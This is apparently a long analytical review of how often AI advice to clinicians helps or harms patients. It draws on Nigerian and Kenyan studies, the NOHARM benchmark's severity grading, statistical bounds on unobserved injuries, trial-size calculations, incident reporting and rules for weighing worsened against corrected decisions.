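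### A second doctor for the same patient

A reviewer who reads a note knows only what the clinician asked and wrote down. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having a physician examine each patient as well. The Gates Foundation and the World Bank funded the study, a working paper that has not been peer-reviewed.

The researchers enrolled 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, from January to May 2025. A community health worker with a three-year diploma saw each patient first, wrote a plan, read a language model's comments on it and revised it. A physician then saw the patient independently and provided the treatment. Later, the physician rated the health worker's original and revised plans without being told which was which. Because of a software error, some physicians always saw the original plan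 first, so the researchers used only the later patients for these ratings, about 450 in the main comparisons.

Nobody treated a patient according to the health workers' plans, so the study cannot show whether the advice injured anyone. But unlike the Kenyan trial, it compares a clinician's decisions for the same real patient before and after advice.

The health workers said the tool helped them provide better care for 95 percent of patients, and they changed their prescriptions for 54 percent. But the physicians saw little improvement, finding at least one error in 64 percent of the original plans and in about 63 percent of the revised ones. The share of plans with a missing drug fell by 2.5 percentage points, from 38 percent, while tests that the physicians considered unhelpful rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

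The share of plans that would lead to the greatest loss of healthy life for the patient fell by about one percentage point, from roughly 3 percent, but this result was borderline. The physicians could guess which plan was the revised one slightly better than chance. Prejudice against AI doesn't explain their lukewarm assessment, because they tended to rate a plan more favourably when they thought AI had helped with it.

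Three academic doctors then reviewed 59 of the cases, using the physician's notes, the test results and both of the health worker's plans. These doctors had more training than the clinic physicians but had not met the patients. The 59 cases are not typical, because the researchers chose ones in which the clinic physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans.

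| Change after AI advice, same 59 patients | Academic doctors, notes only | Clinic physicians, who saw the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | −16 points (−24 to −7) | −4 points (−13 to +6) |
| Plans that risked short-term harm | −13 points (−21 to −4) | −5 points (−17 to +7) |
| Plans that risked long-term harm | −8 points (−14 to −3) | −7 points (−14 to +1) |

The ranges are approximate 95 percent intervals calculated from the published standard errors. The two groups of reviewers were closest on long-term harm and furthest apart on which plan was better overall. The academic doctors clearly favoured the revised plans, while the clinic physicians slightly favoured the originals.

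Abaluck and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The tool prompted health workers to treat it, and the academic doctors gave this more credit than the clinic physicians did. The academic doctors may have been right, since they had more training and high blood pressure does its damage over many years. But the clinic physicians may have known that a particular patient had come about something else and was unlikely to keep taking the tablets. The study doesn't establish which group was right, so it doesn't prove that reviewers who read only notes overrate AI, though it does show that a change in a plan can look like a clear improvement on paper but only a slight one to the doctor who met the patient.

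For a check that did not depend on anyone's opinion, the researchers offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. After reading the advice, health workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, which saved money without affecting care. They also added 27 anaemia tests, but only one (about 4 percent) was positive. The rate among everyone in the anaemia comparison was 11 percent, so the tool was not identifying the patients more likely to have anaemia. One of the 15 urine tests they added was positive. The share of treatment decisions that didn't fit the test results barely changed, from 7.4 to 7.0 percent.

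In one case, sound advice led to a worse plan. The tool told a health worker to wait for a positive malaria test before starting treatment. The health worker deleted the test from the plan but kept the malaria drug. The patient did have malaria, so the treatment would have been right by luck.

The researchers also used GPT-5 to compare the tool's recommendations with the physicians' plans. The tool suggested an average of almost four changes per patient. Of these, 53 percent would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's and 35 percent would have moved it further away. Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions. Of the suggestions they followed, 58 percent brought the plan closer and 35 percent moved it further away, so they did little to filter out unhelpful advice. Giving the model the physician's observations of the patient improved its suggestions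 about tests but otherwise made little difference, so incomplete notes explain only part of the problem.

The physicians are an imperfect standard too. They failed to order a test for most of the patients whose blood results indicated anaemia, so some advice that moved a plan away from what the physicians chose may have been good.

The study may not reflect how the tool would perform elsewhere. The health workers said they would normally have referred 77 percent of these patients to a physician. They also weren't responsible for the actual treatment, so they may have accepted or ignored advice more casually than usual.

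### Why better ratings have not become better outcomes

Treatment failure is so rare in these clinics that the Kenyan trial would probably have missed a benefit of the size that the ratings suggest. Suppose treatment errors cause every failure, and a tool that prevents 13 percent of the errors also prevents 13 percent of the failures. The failure rate would then fall from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 17. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall from 20 to 10. One would therefore expect a statistically non-significant result even if the tool works as well as the raters in the OpenAI study thought. This is the best-supported explanation, but it doesn't show that the tool helps patients, because a useless tool would probably have produced a non-significant result too.

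Most of the patients would also have recovered no matter what the clinician decided. About 60 percent of those in the trial had a fever or an infection, and in the OpenAI study about 96 percent of the patients who answered the phone felt better within about a week, with or without the tool. A cold goes away even if the clinician wrongly prescribes an antibiotic, and the antibiotic's harms, such as side effects and resistant bacteria, may be too mild to count as treatment failure or may fall on other people. Better care for blood pressure or diabetes would take years to affect anyone's health. If this explanation is right, trials with sicker patients or longer follow-up should find larger effects, but these could be good or bad, because mild illness hides the consequences of worsened decisions as well as corrected ones.

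The ratings may also overstate how much the decisions improved. All three Kenyan studies judged quality from notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller ones. In the trial, clinicians could also copy its suggestions into the record. A clinician who adds a recommended warning to the note without telling the patient will get a better rating for the same care. The Nigerian results fit this explanation, as do the trial's results, in which raters scored plans higher but there was no detected improvement in antibiotic prescribing. Fuller notes can't explain all of the improvement, though. Notes also record which drugs the clinician prescribed, and raters in the OpenAI study found fewer wrong drugs as well as fewer missing details.

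The remaining possibility is that the tools helped some patients by correcting decisions and hurt others by making decisions worse. The Nigerian study has the most direct evidence for this. The clinic physicians judged that the health worker's original plan would do less harm than the revised one for about a quarter of patients. When they estimated how much healthy life the patient would lose under each plan, the original was better for about 14 percent. The revised plan was better only slightly more often on either measure. Some of these preferences must be noise, since many of the plans were very similar, and a plan can be worse than another without being wrong. Still, frequent changes for better and for worse would explain how health workers could revise more than half of their prescriptions with so little overall improvement.

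There is less sign of this in Kenya. The safety review found more risks removed than harmful recommendations adopted, and in the OpenAI study no type of error was significantly more common with the tool. But those error rates are group averages, which can stay the same or fall even when the tool makes some decisions worse.

Penda may already have the records to settle this. Its system sent the clinician's notes to the model at several points in each visit, even when the clinician never saw the advice. Reviewers could compare the first and final plans from visits where clinicians saw the advice with those from visits where they didn't. This would provide the control group that the before-and-after studies of images and written cases lacked.

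## What would it take to estimate how often patients are harmed, and how badly?

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how often AI advice injures patients relative to how often clinicians use it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, looked at evidence from device recalls, experiments and live clinics and found no such figure, though they chose their sources by hand and may have missed one. The gap isn't surprising, because wrong advice injures a patient only if several things happen in a row, and most studies observe just one or two of them.

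### The chain from advice to injury

A clinician has to consult the tool, the tool has to give wrong advice, the advice has to displace a decision that would have been right, and the new decision has to injure the patient. Multiplying the four probabilities gives the rate of harm from adopted wrong advice:

harm per consultation = *u* × *e* × *d* × *i*

Here *u* is the share of consultations in which the clinician uses the tool, and *e* is the share of those in which its advice is wrong. *d* is the share of wrong advice that turns a right decision into a wrong one, and *i* is the extra risk of injury from the wrong decision. *i* includes only the extra risk because some patients come to harm after right decisions too. If 3 percent of patients go to hospital after the right treatment and 5 percent after the wrong one, *i* is 2 percentage points.

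The table follows 100,000 consultations through the chain, using figures from the Kenyan safety review where they exist.

| Link | Value | Consultations left | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician uses the tool (*u*) | 46.8% | 46,800 | Usage records |
| Advice is wrong (*e*) | 7.8% | about 3,650 | Reviewers' judgement of potential harm |
| Advice displaces a right decision (*d*) | 20% | about 730 | Borrowed from experiments elsewhere |
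| Decision injures the patient (*i*) | 1% to 5% | 7 to 37 | A guess |

The 20 percent comes from two studies of diagnosis. In the ear study, doctors made 65 assessments of photographs that the AI had got wrong, and the AI changed at most 13 of those assessments from right to wrong. In the Spanish simulation, seeing a wrong suggestion lowered the share of correct first diagnoses by about 18 percentage points. The Kenyan reviewers objected most often to drugs rather than diagnoses, so the true value there could be quite different.

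The 7 to 37 injuries are therefore not an estimate, but the calculation shows that the most important gap in the evidence is the value of *i*. The number of injuries is proportional to *i*, and nobody knows whether *i* is closer to 0.1 percent or 10 percent.

Even accurate values can give a wrong estimate if they come from different cases. Suppose half of a clinic's consultations are easy and half are hard. The tool is wrong in 1 percent of the easy ones and 15 percent of the hard ones. Clinicians without the tool would be right in 95 percent of the easy ones and 30 percent of the hard ones. Multiplying the tool's average error rate (8 percent) by the clinicians' average accuracy (62.5 percent) suggests that in 5 percent of consultations, the tool is wrong and the clinician would have been right without it. The true figure is 2.7 percent, because the tool makes most of its mistakes on cases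 that clinicians would also get wrong. Researchers can avoid this error by measuring all the links on the same consultations.

The chain also leaves out some kinds of harm. A clinician may read sound advice and then spoil a good plan, which needs a separate calculation. Patients can also be harmed when the tool wasn't used in their own care. Sebin and Karaman Sebin point out that correct advice can generate more referrals than specialists can handle, so other patients wait longer.

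### Which links researchers have measured

Usage is the easiest part of the estimate to measure, at least when the tool is part of the patient record. In their safety review, Agweyu and colleagues found that in July 2024 clinicians used the tool in 29 percent of consultations at one clinic and 54 percent at another, and by September one clinic had reached 81 percent. An average for the whole network hides how much more exposed some clinics' patients are than others. If a clinician asks a general chatbot on her phone instead, the clinic may have no record of it.

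The measured rate of wrong advice depends on which responses the reviewers read. The Kenyan clinicians sometimes used the tool more than once for the same patient, so the sample of 1,469 consultations contained 1,880 responses, and the reviewers assessed only the first response in each consultation. In the later trial, Agweyu and colleagues had experts rate only responses that had raised the tool's most serious alert, so the rate they found may not apply to its other responses.

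No study has measured displacement properly in a live clinic. In the safety review, harmful advice reached the final record in 67 of 115 consultations, but Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't know what a clinician had in mind but hadn't yet written down. A clinician who types "cough, fever" and opens the tool may already intend to prescribe an antibiotic. Clinicians also introduced a new risk in 13 consultations through changes that didn't come from the tool, so its advice doesn't explain every plan that gets worse.

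There is almost no evidence on how decisions made with AI advice affect patients. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a review that identified 4,609 studies of language models in clinical medicine. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and only 19 of those were prospective randomised trials.

### Harm prevented

An estimate of the harm caused by AI advice is hard to interpret without an estimate of the harm it prevents, made in the same way. Both estimates start with the same use of the tool, but for the advice to prevent harm, the clinician's unaided decision has to be wrong, the advice has to correct it, and the correction has to spare the patient an injury.

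In the Kenyan sample, 37 percent of the clinicians' initial notes raised a safety concern, and the tool fully or partly removed the risk in 22 percent of those. That is about 3,760 safer plans for every 100,000 consultations at the clinics, compared with the 730 worsened decisions in the table above. On these figures, the tool would prevent more injuries than it causes unless a worsened decision is at least five times as likely to injure someone as a mistake that the tool corrects. If every adopted piece of harmful advice had displaced a right decision, there would be about 2,130 worsened decisions, and that threshold would fall from five times to less than twice. Incomplete notes make the count of safer plans uncertain too, because a clinician who was about to write down a sensible plan anyway would be counted as one whom the tool corrected.

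A fair comparison of the tool's benefits and harms uses potential harm on both sides or actual harm on both sides. The 118 plans that the tool made safer represent potential harms avoided, while the finding that no patient came to harm from its advice refers to actual injuries. Nobody can observe the injuries that the 118 patients would otherwise have had, and some may well have had none.

Even the potential harms are hard to compare, because the reviewers used different scales. They rated concerns about the clinicians' notes for both severity and likelihood. Of the 547 notes with a concern, they judged the possible harm severe or life-threatening in 137 and considered harm guaranteed in 42. For the tool's harmful advice, Agweyu and colleagues report only whether the concern was major or minor. A tool could remove more risks than it adds and still injure more people than it protects, if the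 risks it adds are worse or more likely to lead to harm.

### How the NOHARM benchmark grades severity

Injuries range from a day of nausea to death, so a count of injuries leaves out much of what patients care about. The most detailed attempt to grade the severity of bad AI advice is NOHARM, the benchmark (a standard set of test cases) that includes the melanoma patient from the start of this discussion.

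Wu and colleagues began with 4,356 questions to the Stanford specialists from 2023 and 2024. Three physicians read a random selection and chose 149 that were detailed enough and clinically important. They changed details such as exact ages and laboratory values to prevent patients from being identified, and specialists then checked each case and its recommended answer. The final set has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties.

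To list the actions someone might take for each patient, the researchers next asked eight language models for good and bad suggestions. They got 17,278 suggestions and merged similar ones into 4,249 actions. The bad suggestions matter because a scoring sheet that lists only right actions can't penalise dangerous ones.

Three physicians then rated every action from 1 to 9 without seeing each other's ratings. The scale takes its nine points from the RAND/UCLA method, which expert panels use to judge whether a treatment's benefits outweigh its risks, and its tiers of harm from the World Health Organization's classification of patient safety incidents. In that classification, severe harm shortens life, does major lasting damage or requires life-saving treatment. The further a rating is from 5, the worse the potential harm of getting that action wrong.

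| Rating | The error would be | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Leaving it out | Severe |
| 8 | Leaving it out | Moderate |
| 7 | Leaving it out | Mild |
| 4 to 6 | Neither (uncertain) | None assigned |
| 3 | Doing it | Mild |
| 2 | Doing it | Moderate |
| 1 | Doing it | Severe |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rate it severe. If two of them rate an urgent scan at 9 and the third rates it at 8, leaving out the scan counts as a moderate error. Wu and colleagues adopted this rule because judgements of severe harm are especially noisy.

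The physicians' ratings were "concordant" for 95.5 percent of the actions that clearly did or didn't belong in the plan, but three ratings count as concordant if they merely fall within a three-point range. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 qualify, even though one physician expects mild harm and another expects severe harm. The physicians agreed more closely on 84 percent of actions, with at least two ratings identical and the third no more than a point away.

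Finally, an automated grader compares each AI system's written plan with the list for that case. The main measure of severity is the share of cases in which the plan contains at least one potentially severe error. In the 2026 version of the benchmark, this ranged from 2.9 percent for the safest system to 24.6 percent for the least safe. The researchers also ran variants of each case with extra details that shouldn't affect the advice, but these variants cover the same 100 clinical problems. So 2.9 percent is equivalent to about three cases, and a different set of cases could easily change the ranking of the best systems.

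### Doing nothing as a baseline

A plan that recommends nothing contained a potentially severe error in 37 of the 100 cases. Its errors can only be omissions, so each of those cases had at least one action that all three physicians thought it severely harmful to leave out.

A system can make a severe omission only in those 37 cases, which makes the AI systems' scores easier to interpret. Omissions made up over 80 percent of severe errors overall. If they accounted for about four-fifths of each system's cases with severe errors, the least safe system missed a vital action in roughly 20 of the 37 cases and the safest in about two.

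Wu and colleagues argue that withholding AI advice can also do harm, since every system they tested did better than the baseline of doing nothing. This is reasonable for patients who would otherwise wait months for a specialist, but doing nothing is a low bar for a tool that advises clinicians, who would normally do something even without it.

An earlier version of the paper has a better comparison, because it sets the models' advice against what a clinician might have done alone. Ten internists wrote plans for 30 of the cases, using ordinary references but no AI. On a safety score that gave more weight to severe errors, the best model scored 9.7 points higher than the internists and the weakest scored 19.2 points lower. The study was small, and the models are now old.

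The earlier version also found that a plan offering only reassurance was severely harmful in about 29 percent of cases. The plans in both versions recommend almost nothing, so most of the rise to 37 percent must come from changes in how the researchers scored them. A difference of several percentage points between two studies of potential harm may therefore come more from the scoring than from the advice.

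### From potential harm to actual harm

A high severity rating means an error could have grave consequences, but the raters didn't separately estimate how likely those consequences were. For example, forgetting to tell patients to come back if a headache gets worse might be fatal for one in a thousand and make no difference to the rest. Wu and colleagues warn that their harm rates come from a selected set of cases and should not be taken as rates of real clinical events.

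The grader is strict about actions that a plan only implies, which inflates the number of omissions, while the unanimity rule reduces the number of errors that count as severe. There is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out. The strictness doesn't seem to come from a faulty grader, because in a check of 1,410 ratings the grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another (0.80 against 0.78, where 1 is perfect).

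The benchmark also scores each plan as if the clinician would follow it exactly, an assumption that matters most for omissions. A clinician who has already decided to order a blood test will usually order it even if the chatbot doesn't mention it. Suppose advice contains 100 severe errors, 80 of them omissions and 20 commissions. If 20 percent of the commissions and 4 percent of the omissions displace a right decision, the advice worsens about 7 decisions, compared with 20 if the 20 percent rate applied to every error. The 4 percent is invented, and the real rate would probably be higher for clinicians who consult the tool before they have a plan, because they may never think of the missing test.

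The rates may not apply to other patients either. The cases were outpatient questions that had puzzled a primary care physician, so they were harder than most visits but less urgent than most hospital admissions. The raters mostly came from academic medical centres, where doctors may order more tests and referrals than elsewhere.

Estimating total harm would also require knowing how much worse a severe injury is than a mild one. NOHARM's overall score gives a severe error 24 times the weight of a mild one, but Wu and colleagues chose those weights because they kept the ranking of the systems stable, not because they reflected how much health patients lose. The physicians in the Nigerian study came closer to a usable measure by estimating how much healthy life a patient would lose under each plan, though their estimates were also only opinions.

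### What finding no injuries can rule out

Suppose that researchers follow 1,469 consultations, the size of the Kenyan sample, and none of them leads to an adverse event. The risk could still be above zero. If the true risk per consultation is *p*, the chance of seeing no events in *n* consultations is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent:

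(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 1,469 consultations, the 95 percent upper bound is 3/1,469, or about 204 injuries per 100,000 consultations. Clinicians at the Kenyan clinics used the tool 36,670 times during the three-month review, so a sample with no injuries would be compatible with up to about 75 injuries in that period.

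The evidence is thinner than that, because Penda's team checked for injuries only in the 115 consultations with potentially harmful advice. They found none, so the upper bound on *i*, the risk of injury once the advice has gone wrong, is 2.6 percent across all 115 and 4.5 percent across the 67 where the clinician adopted the advice. Multiplying the 4.5 percent by 67/1,469, the share of consultations with adopted harmful advice, gives the same 204 per 100,000. That bound therefore still applies to harmful advice that the reviewers spotted, but not to anything they missed in the other 1,354 consultations.

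The bound also assumes that the follow-up would have found every injury. If clinic records and incident reports include only one injury in ten, the bound is ten times as high, or about 2 percent of consultations.

The randomised trial gives a tighter limit. Agweyu and colleagues analysed 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool, and the independent reviewers attributed no deaths or hospitalisations to it. Taken at face value, that rules out a rate of such harm above about 64 per 100,000 patients within two weeks. Comparing total deaths and hospitalisations between the two groups could not rule out about 300 extra per 100,000. Most of the apparent precision therefore depends on the reviewers recognising any injury the tool caused.

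Showing that the risk of injury is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 consultations without an injury, and confidence that someone would have noticed if one had occurred.

### How large a trial would have to be

Researchers can avoid judging the cause of each injury by randomising clinicians and comparing the rates of bad outcomes. The difficulty is the number of patients. To compare two proportions, *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, each group needs about

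*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

patients. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 to 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Take a rise in treatment failures from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, which is the raw difference between the groups in the Kenyan trial. The formula gives about 81,000 patients per group.

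The trial was designed to detect a fall from 2 percent to 1 percent, which by the same formula requires only about 2,300 patients per group. The required number grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a difference one-fifth the size takes at least 25 times as many patients. Here it takes about 35 times as many, because outcomes also vary more when failures are more common.

Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information than an unrelated patient would. Agweyu and colleagues assumed about 90 patients per clinician and multiplied their sample size by 1.5 to allow for this clustering. The same adjustment raises 81,000 patients per group to about 121,000.

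Detecting the smaller difference would take more clinicians, not just more patients from the same ones. Once researchers have seen hundreds of a clinician's patients, they learn little more about that clinician from additional ones. If patients of the same clinician are as alike as the factor of 1.5 implies, a trial of this design with the 103 clinicians in Kenya could not detect the smaller difference however long it ran. With 90 patients per clinician, such a trial would need about 2,700 clinicians.

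Even then, the result would be only a net effect, and the injuries may be much rarer than this example assumes. Detecting a rise of 37 per 100,000, the top of the range in the first table, would take more than 2 million patients per group before allowing for clustering. Finding harm that rare requires examining individual cases.

### Tracing injuries to advice

Monitoring can measure the rate of harm in ordinary care only if the tool logs every consultation in which a clinician saw its advice, not just those in which something went wrong. The log also needs the text of the advice and the software version, because an update can change the error rate.

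Investigators also need to know what the clinician planned to do before seeing the advice. The Kenyan notes were only a rough record of this, because clinicians had often not finished writing them when the advice appeared. Asking clinicians to commit to a plan first would give a clearer record, but it might change what they decide.

Someone then has to contact the patients rather than wait to hear from them. In the Kenyan trial, research assistants who couldn't reach a patient called again every day, and Agweyu and colleagues lost touch with fewer than 1 percent. Investigators had to report every serious adverse event to an independent safety board within 48 hours of learning of it, and the board could recommend stopping the trial. A clinic that monitors a tool indefinitely could probably do this only for a random sample of patients.

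The hardest task is deciding whether the advice caused an injury, that is, whether the patient would have avoided the injury if the clinician hadn't seen the advice. In the trial, the physicians who judged treatment failures didn't see what the tool had recommended, which kept their opinions about AI out of the judgement. Reviewers who judge whether advice caused an injury have to read the advice, so they can't be blinded in this way.

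One answer is to split the task between two panels. The first, without seeing the advice, decides whether the patient was injured and whether a wrong decision caused the injury. The second then compares the clinician's original plan with the advice and the final decision.

The second panel will still tend to blame any advice that matches the mistake, even if the clinician would have made that mistake alone. To measure this tendency, a study can run the tool for all clinicians but hide its advice from some, as the Penda study with OpenAI did. The panel then reviews injuries from both groups with the advice attached, without knowing which clinicians saw it. Suppose the panel blames the advice for 30 injuries in the group that saw it and 18 in an equally large group that didn't. The hidden advice can't have caused any of those 18, so a better estimate of the number caused by advice in the first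 group is 30 minus 18, or 12.

The same reviews can estimate how much harm the advice could prevent. In the group where the advice was hidden, the panel can count injuries that sound advice would have averted, although it can only guess whether clinicians would have followed that advice.

### Incident reports

Few health systems are likely to have all of this, so outside research studies they depend largely on incident reports from staff. The Patient Safety Authority's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (2025) describes a preliminary search for reports involving AI in Pennsylvania's statewide reporting system. In most of the reports in the sample, AI had caught a problem, such as a finding on a scan that a person had missed, or been used to try to prevent one. Only a few described AI as a cause. In one of those, new software for a monitoring device produced so many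 notifications that staff were slow to notice an urgent finding.

This is weak evidence that AI advice is safe. The AI in the sample mainly monitored patients, read images or transcribed dictation, so the search provides little evidence about advice from chatbots. The Patient Safety Authority also warns that staff may not mention AI in a report, or even know that the software uses it, and that a wrong recommendation may go unnoticed until much later. Reports probably also favour AI, because software that catches a missed fracture has obviously helped, whereas a mistake made by following bad advice looks like the clinician's own.

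Reports about devices have a different problem, which is that they don't show how often the devices were used. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 reports on devices that use machine learning. Actual harm was described in 16 percent of the reports, and near misses in 4 percent. That is about 43 harmful events, which would be very few in ten million uses but alarming in ten thousand. The reports also rarely separate the AI's part in an event from that of the hardware or the user.

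Surveys of managers don't supply the denominator either. AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care* reports that ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, surveyed 124 quality and safety leaders. Nearly a third had come across an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9 percent reported an AI error that had reached a patient or had some other effect. These are percentages of leaders, and a leader who oversees a large hospital could easily hear of one bad output among a million good ones.

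ECRI has opened its national problem-reporting network to errors and near misses involving AI. According to HIT Consultant, ECRI's engineers and clinical specialists investigate each report, follow up with the organisation that sent it, and can issue a hazard alert if a design flaw could affect other hospitals. A single well-investigated report can reveal a dangerous fault, but not how common it is. The main difficulty is recognising these events. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* quotes an expert who says there is still no standard way to detect when AI contributed to an error or near miss.

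Incidents of all kinds are under-reported, not just those involving AI. TechTarget reports that ECRI blames complicated reporting systems and workplaces where staff don't feel safe raising concerns. Many places also have no system to report to. *A pathway from fragmentation to interoperability through standards-based enterprise architecture* cites figures from the *Global Patient Safety Report 2024* indicating that 32 percent of countries and 60 percent of healthcare facilities take part in incident reporting and learning systems.

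Incident reports can support an estimate if researchers know what share of injuries they capture. A hospital could follow up a random sample of patients and check how many of the injuries it finds were also reported. If follow-up finds 20 injuries and staff reported 4 of them, reports capture about one in five, so 10 reports from the same group of patients would suggest about 50 injuries. The hospital would need to calculate this share separately for AI-related injuries, because staff are probably much less likely to notice that a colleague decided against a test because of a chatbot's advice than that a patient fell out of bed.

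The reports also need more detail. The Patient Safety Authority asks staff to write "AI" in the description and name the software. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose a longer list, including the software version, what the user entered, what the tool produced, how the user responded, what happened to the patient and, where possible, how many times people had used the tool. Their list omits the clinician's plan before seeing the advice, which an investigator would need to tell whether the advice made the decision worse.

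## How should losses in some cases be weighed against gains on average?

A clinic usually has to decide whether to use a tool before anyone knows how many patients its advice will harm. The simplest way to weigh the decisions it improves against those it makes worse is to treat every wrong decision as equally bad.

### When accuracy breaks even

Suppose advice raises clinicians' accuracy by *g* percentage points when it is right and lowers it by *l* points when it is wrong, both compared with no advice. If a share *e* of the advice is wrong, the average change in accuracy is

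*g*(1 − *e*) − *l* × *e*

which is zero when *e* = *g*/(*g* + *l*). With *g* = 10 and *l* = 20, the tool breaks even when a third of its advice is wrong. At an error rate of 10 percent it raises accuracy by 7 points, and at 40 percent it lowers accuracy by 2.

By this formula, the break-even error rate for lay participants in the skin experiment was 39 percent with written explanations and 37 percent with the AI's suggestion alone. The AI was wrong about 17 percent of the photographs, so both formats helped on average. The larger losses from written explanations didn't lower the break-even error rate, because the gains were larger too.

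The formula assumes that *g* and *l* stay fixed, but they may not. If a tool improves, clinicians may check it less, so each remaining mistake does more harm. People also don't always stop relying on a tool when it falls below the break-even point. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, they may keep relying on automated diagnosis when its reliability drops below about 75 percent, even if they would do better to ignore it. This research covers automation in general, so the threshold may differ for doctors.

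A bigger problem is that accuracy doesn't measure how dangerous the errors are. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) compared seven clinical AI systems on how often they reached an acceptable final diagnosis and how often they made a potentially unsafe decision along the way. The systems ranked differently on the two measures. They worked through cases themselves rather than advising a clinician, but a clinician can also reach an acceptable diagnosis after making a potentially unsafe decision.

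### An example with 10,000 decisions

Suppose AI advice corrects 800 of 10,000 hypothetical decisions and worsens 200. Severity here means the potential harm of the error that the advice prevented or caused.

| Severity of the error | Corrected | Worsened | Net change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 640 | 120 | 520 fewer |
| Moderate | 144 | 60 | 84 fewer |
| Severe | 16 | 20 | 4 more |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 600 fewer |

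Accuracy rises by 6 percentage points, but the number of severe errors also rises by four. This could happen if clinicians already avoid most dangerous mistakes, leaving few for the tool to correct. There may have been a similar pattern in the American trial of GPT-4 for management decisions, though chance could explain it.

To combine the rows, someone has to decide how much worse a severe error is than a mild one. Suppose a mild error counts as 1, a moderate error as 5 and a severe error as 25. The corrected decisions then add up to 640 + 720 + 400 = 1,760 and the worsened decisions to 120 + 300 + 500 = 920, which gives the tool a net benefit of 840.

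If we keep the other two weights, the net gain becomes a net loss only when one severe error counts for more than 235 mild ones. The reductions in mild and moderate errors are together worth 520 + (84 × 5) = 940, and dividing this by the four extra severe errors gives 235.

That margin isn't necessarily safe. Suppose the average mild error takes away half a day of a patient's good health. If one severe error in 100 kills someone who would otherwise have had 20 more healthy years, the average severe error takes away about 73 days, as much as 146 mild errors, and the tool still does more good than harm. If one in 50 is fatal, the average severe error is as bad as 292 mild errors, and the tool does more harm than good. Nobody has measured these fatality rates, so the answer depends on a number that reviewers can only guess.

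It would also be odd to raise the weight of severe errors so far and leave moderate errors at 5. If each level is *k* times as bad as the one below, the tool breaks even when

520 + 84*k* − 4*k*² = 0

which gives *k* = 26. A severe error would then have to count for more than 676 mild ones to change the result. With the benchmark weights of 1, 8 and 24 that Wu and colleagues use, the tool would be ahead by 1,096, though those weights don't measure how much health patients lose.

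The number of severe errors matters at least as much as the weight given to each. The next table varies the number of severe errors and adjusts the number of mild ones to keep the total at 200 worsened decisions.

| Severe errors among the 200 worsened decisions | Surplus with weights of 1, 5 and 25 | Weight of a severe error at which the tool breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 936 | None |
| 20 | 840 | 235 |
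| 30 | 600 | 68 |
| 40 | 360 | 40 |
| 55 | 0 | 25 |

Ten more severe errors in 10,000 decisions would lower the break-even weight from 235 to 68, but a study of this size couldn't estimate the change in severe errors that precisely. If researchers observed 16 severe errors corrected and 20 caused, the true effect could plausibly be anything from about 8 fewer severe errors to 16 more.

### Maximising expected health

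One position is that a clinic should use the tool whenever it expects patients to be healthier in total as a result. The case for this is easiest to see from the viewpoint of someone who isn't ill yet and is equally likely to be any of the 10,000 patients. If the weights reflect how much each error harms patients' health, she should want her clinic to have the tool, because any rule that required the clinic to reject it would make her prospects worse.

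Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) argue in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* that if the outcome is death and policy-makers aim for anything other than the lowest expected number of deaths, then in general "more people will die".

In the example, this position favours the tool as long as a severe error is less bad than 235 mild ones. But it needs a single set of weights for all patients, and *Ten Commandments for patient-centred treatment* points out that people vary widely in how they balance a given benefit against a given harm. A patient with a minor complaint might accept a few more mild errors to avoid a small risk of a severe one, while someone already very ill might not.

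A total also doesn't show how many people are made worse off. Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, discuss a well-known example in which a treatment cuts the death rate by 28 percentage points in both women and men. It saves 28 percent of women and harms none, but it saves 49 percent of men and kills another 21 percent who would have survived without it. Expected health alone gives no reason to treat one group before the other, but Scauda and colleagues think it uncontroversial that women should come first if there isn't enough treatment for everyone.

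### Giving harm caused more weight than harm left unprevented

Many doctors would say that killing a patient who was going to survive is worse than failing to save one who was going to die. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022) turn this into a formal rule in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*. They sort patients into four groups by whether each would do well with a treatment and whether each would do well without it. These groups correspond to decisions that AI advice corrected, decisions it worsened, and decisions that were right both times or wrong both times. The rule assigns a gain of *u*<sub>g</sub> for each patient the treatment helps and a loss of *u*<sub>l</sub> for each patient it harms, and *u*<sub>l</sub> can be larger than *u*<sub>g</sub>.

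The case for this is strong when the tool is new. By introducing it, the clinic deprived the patients in the 200 worsened decisions of the right care they would otherwise have received. Without the tool, the patients in the 800 corrected decisions would have suffered from mistakes that the clinic's software did not cause.

In the example, the tool fails this test if harm caused counts for more than about 1.9 times as much as harm left unprevented, because 1,760 is about 1.9 times 920. A clinic that counts harm caused double would therefore narrowly reject the tool, since 1,760 − 2 × 920 = −80. If we counted decisions without considering severity, the limit would be 4.

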